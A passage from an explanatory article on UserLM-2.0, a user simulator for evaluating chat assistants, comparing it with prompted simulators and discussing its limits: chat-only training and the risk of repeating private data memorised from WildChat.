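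Prompted models would probably do better still if they had the full list of requirements, as a simulated customer does on τ-bench. Gul and colleagues didn't test this, so there is no evidence that UserLM-2.0 can follow a detailed script. Their results still give two reasons to choose it for such a task: it is cheaper than Luna, although 100 conversations with Luna cost only about 71 cents, and it is better at ending conversations. Luna ended fewer than half of its conversations within six messages, but a developer could fix that with a separate check for when the task is finished, and Qwen3.5-9B, another prompted model, ended 91.1%.

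UserLM-2.0 makes more sense for a developer who wants to know how an assistant copes with users who start out vague and reveal what they want over several turns. It might also be good for training an assistant, but validity is a poor guide to that, since SFTUser-14B worked well in training despite its low validity score. Nobody has yet asked people to try an assistant trained with UserLM-2.0.

### Chat only, and private data

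UserLM-2.0 was trained only on conversations with a chatbot, so its training did not cover sharing files, using tools or checking an agent's work, which people increasingly do with AI systems. Gul and colleagues say the main obstacle to building a simulator for such work is a shortage of varied records of people working with agents, though researchers have begun to collect them from programmers.

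They also warn that a model fine-tuned on users' messages may repeat private information. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in the original WildChat collection, and the maintainers were notified. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), automatic filters had missed some sensitive data, and the maintainers have since taken steps to remove more of it.

The naturalness reward does not prevent the simulator from repeating memorised messages, because the discriminator learns to accept messages from real users. Gul and colleagues suggest training methods that protect privacy, or synthetic training data that still reads naturally, but UserLM-2.0 uses neither. A company that trained a simulator on its own customers' chats would face the same problem, and those customers, unlike WildChat's users, may never have agreed to make their conversations public.
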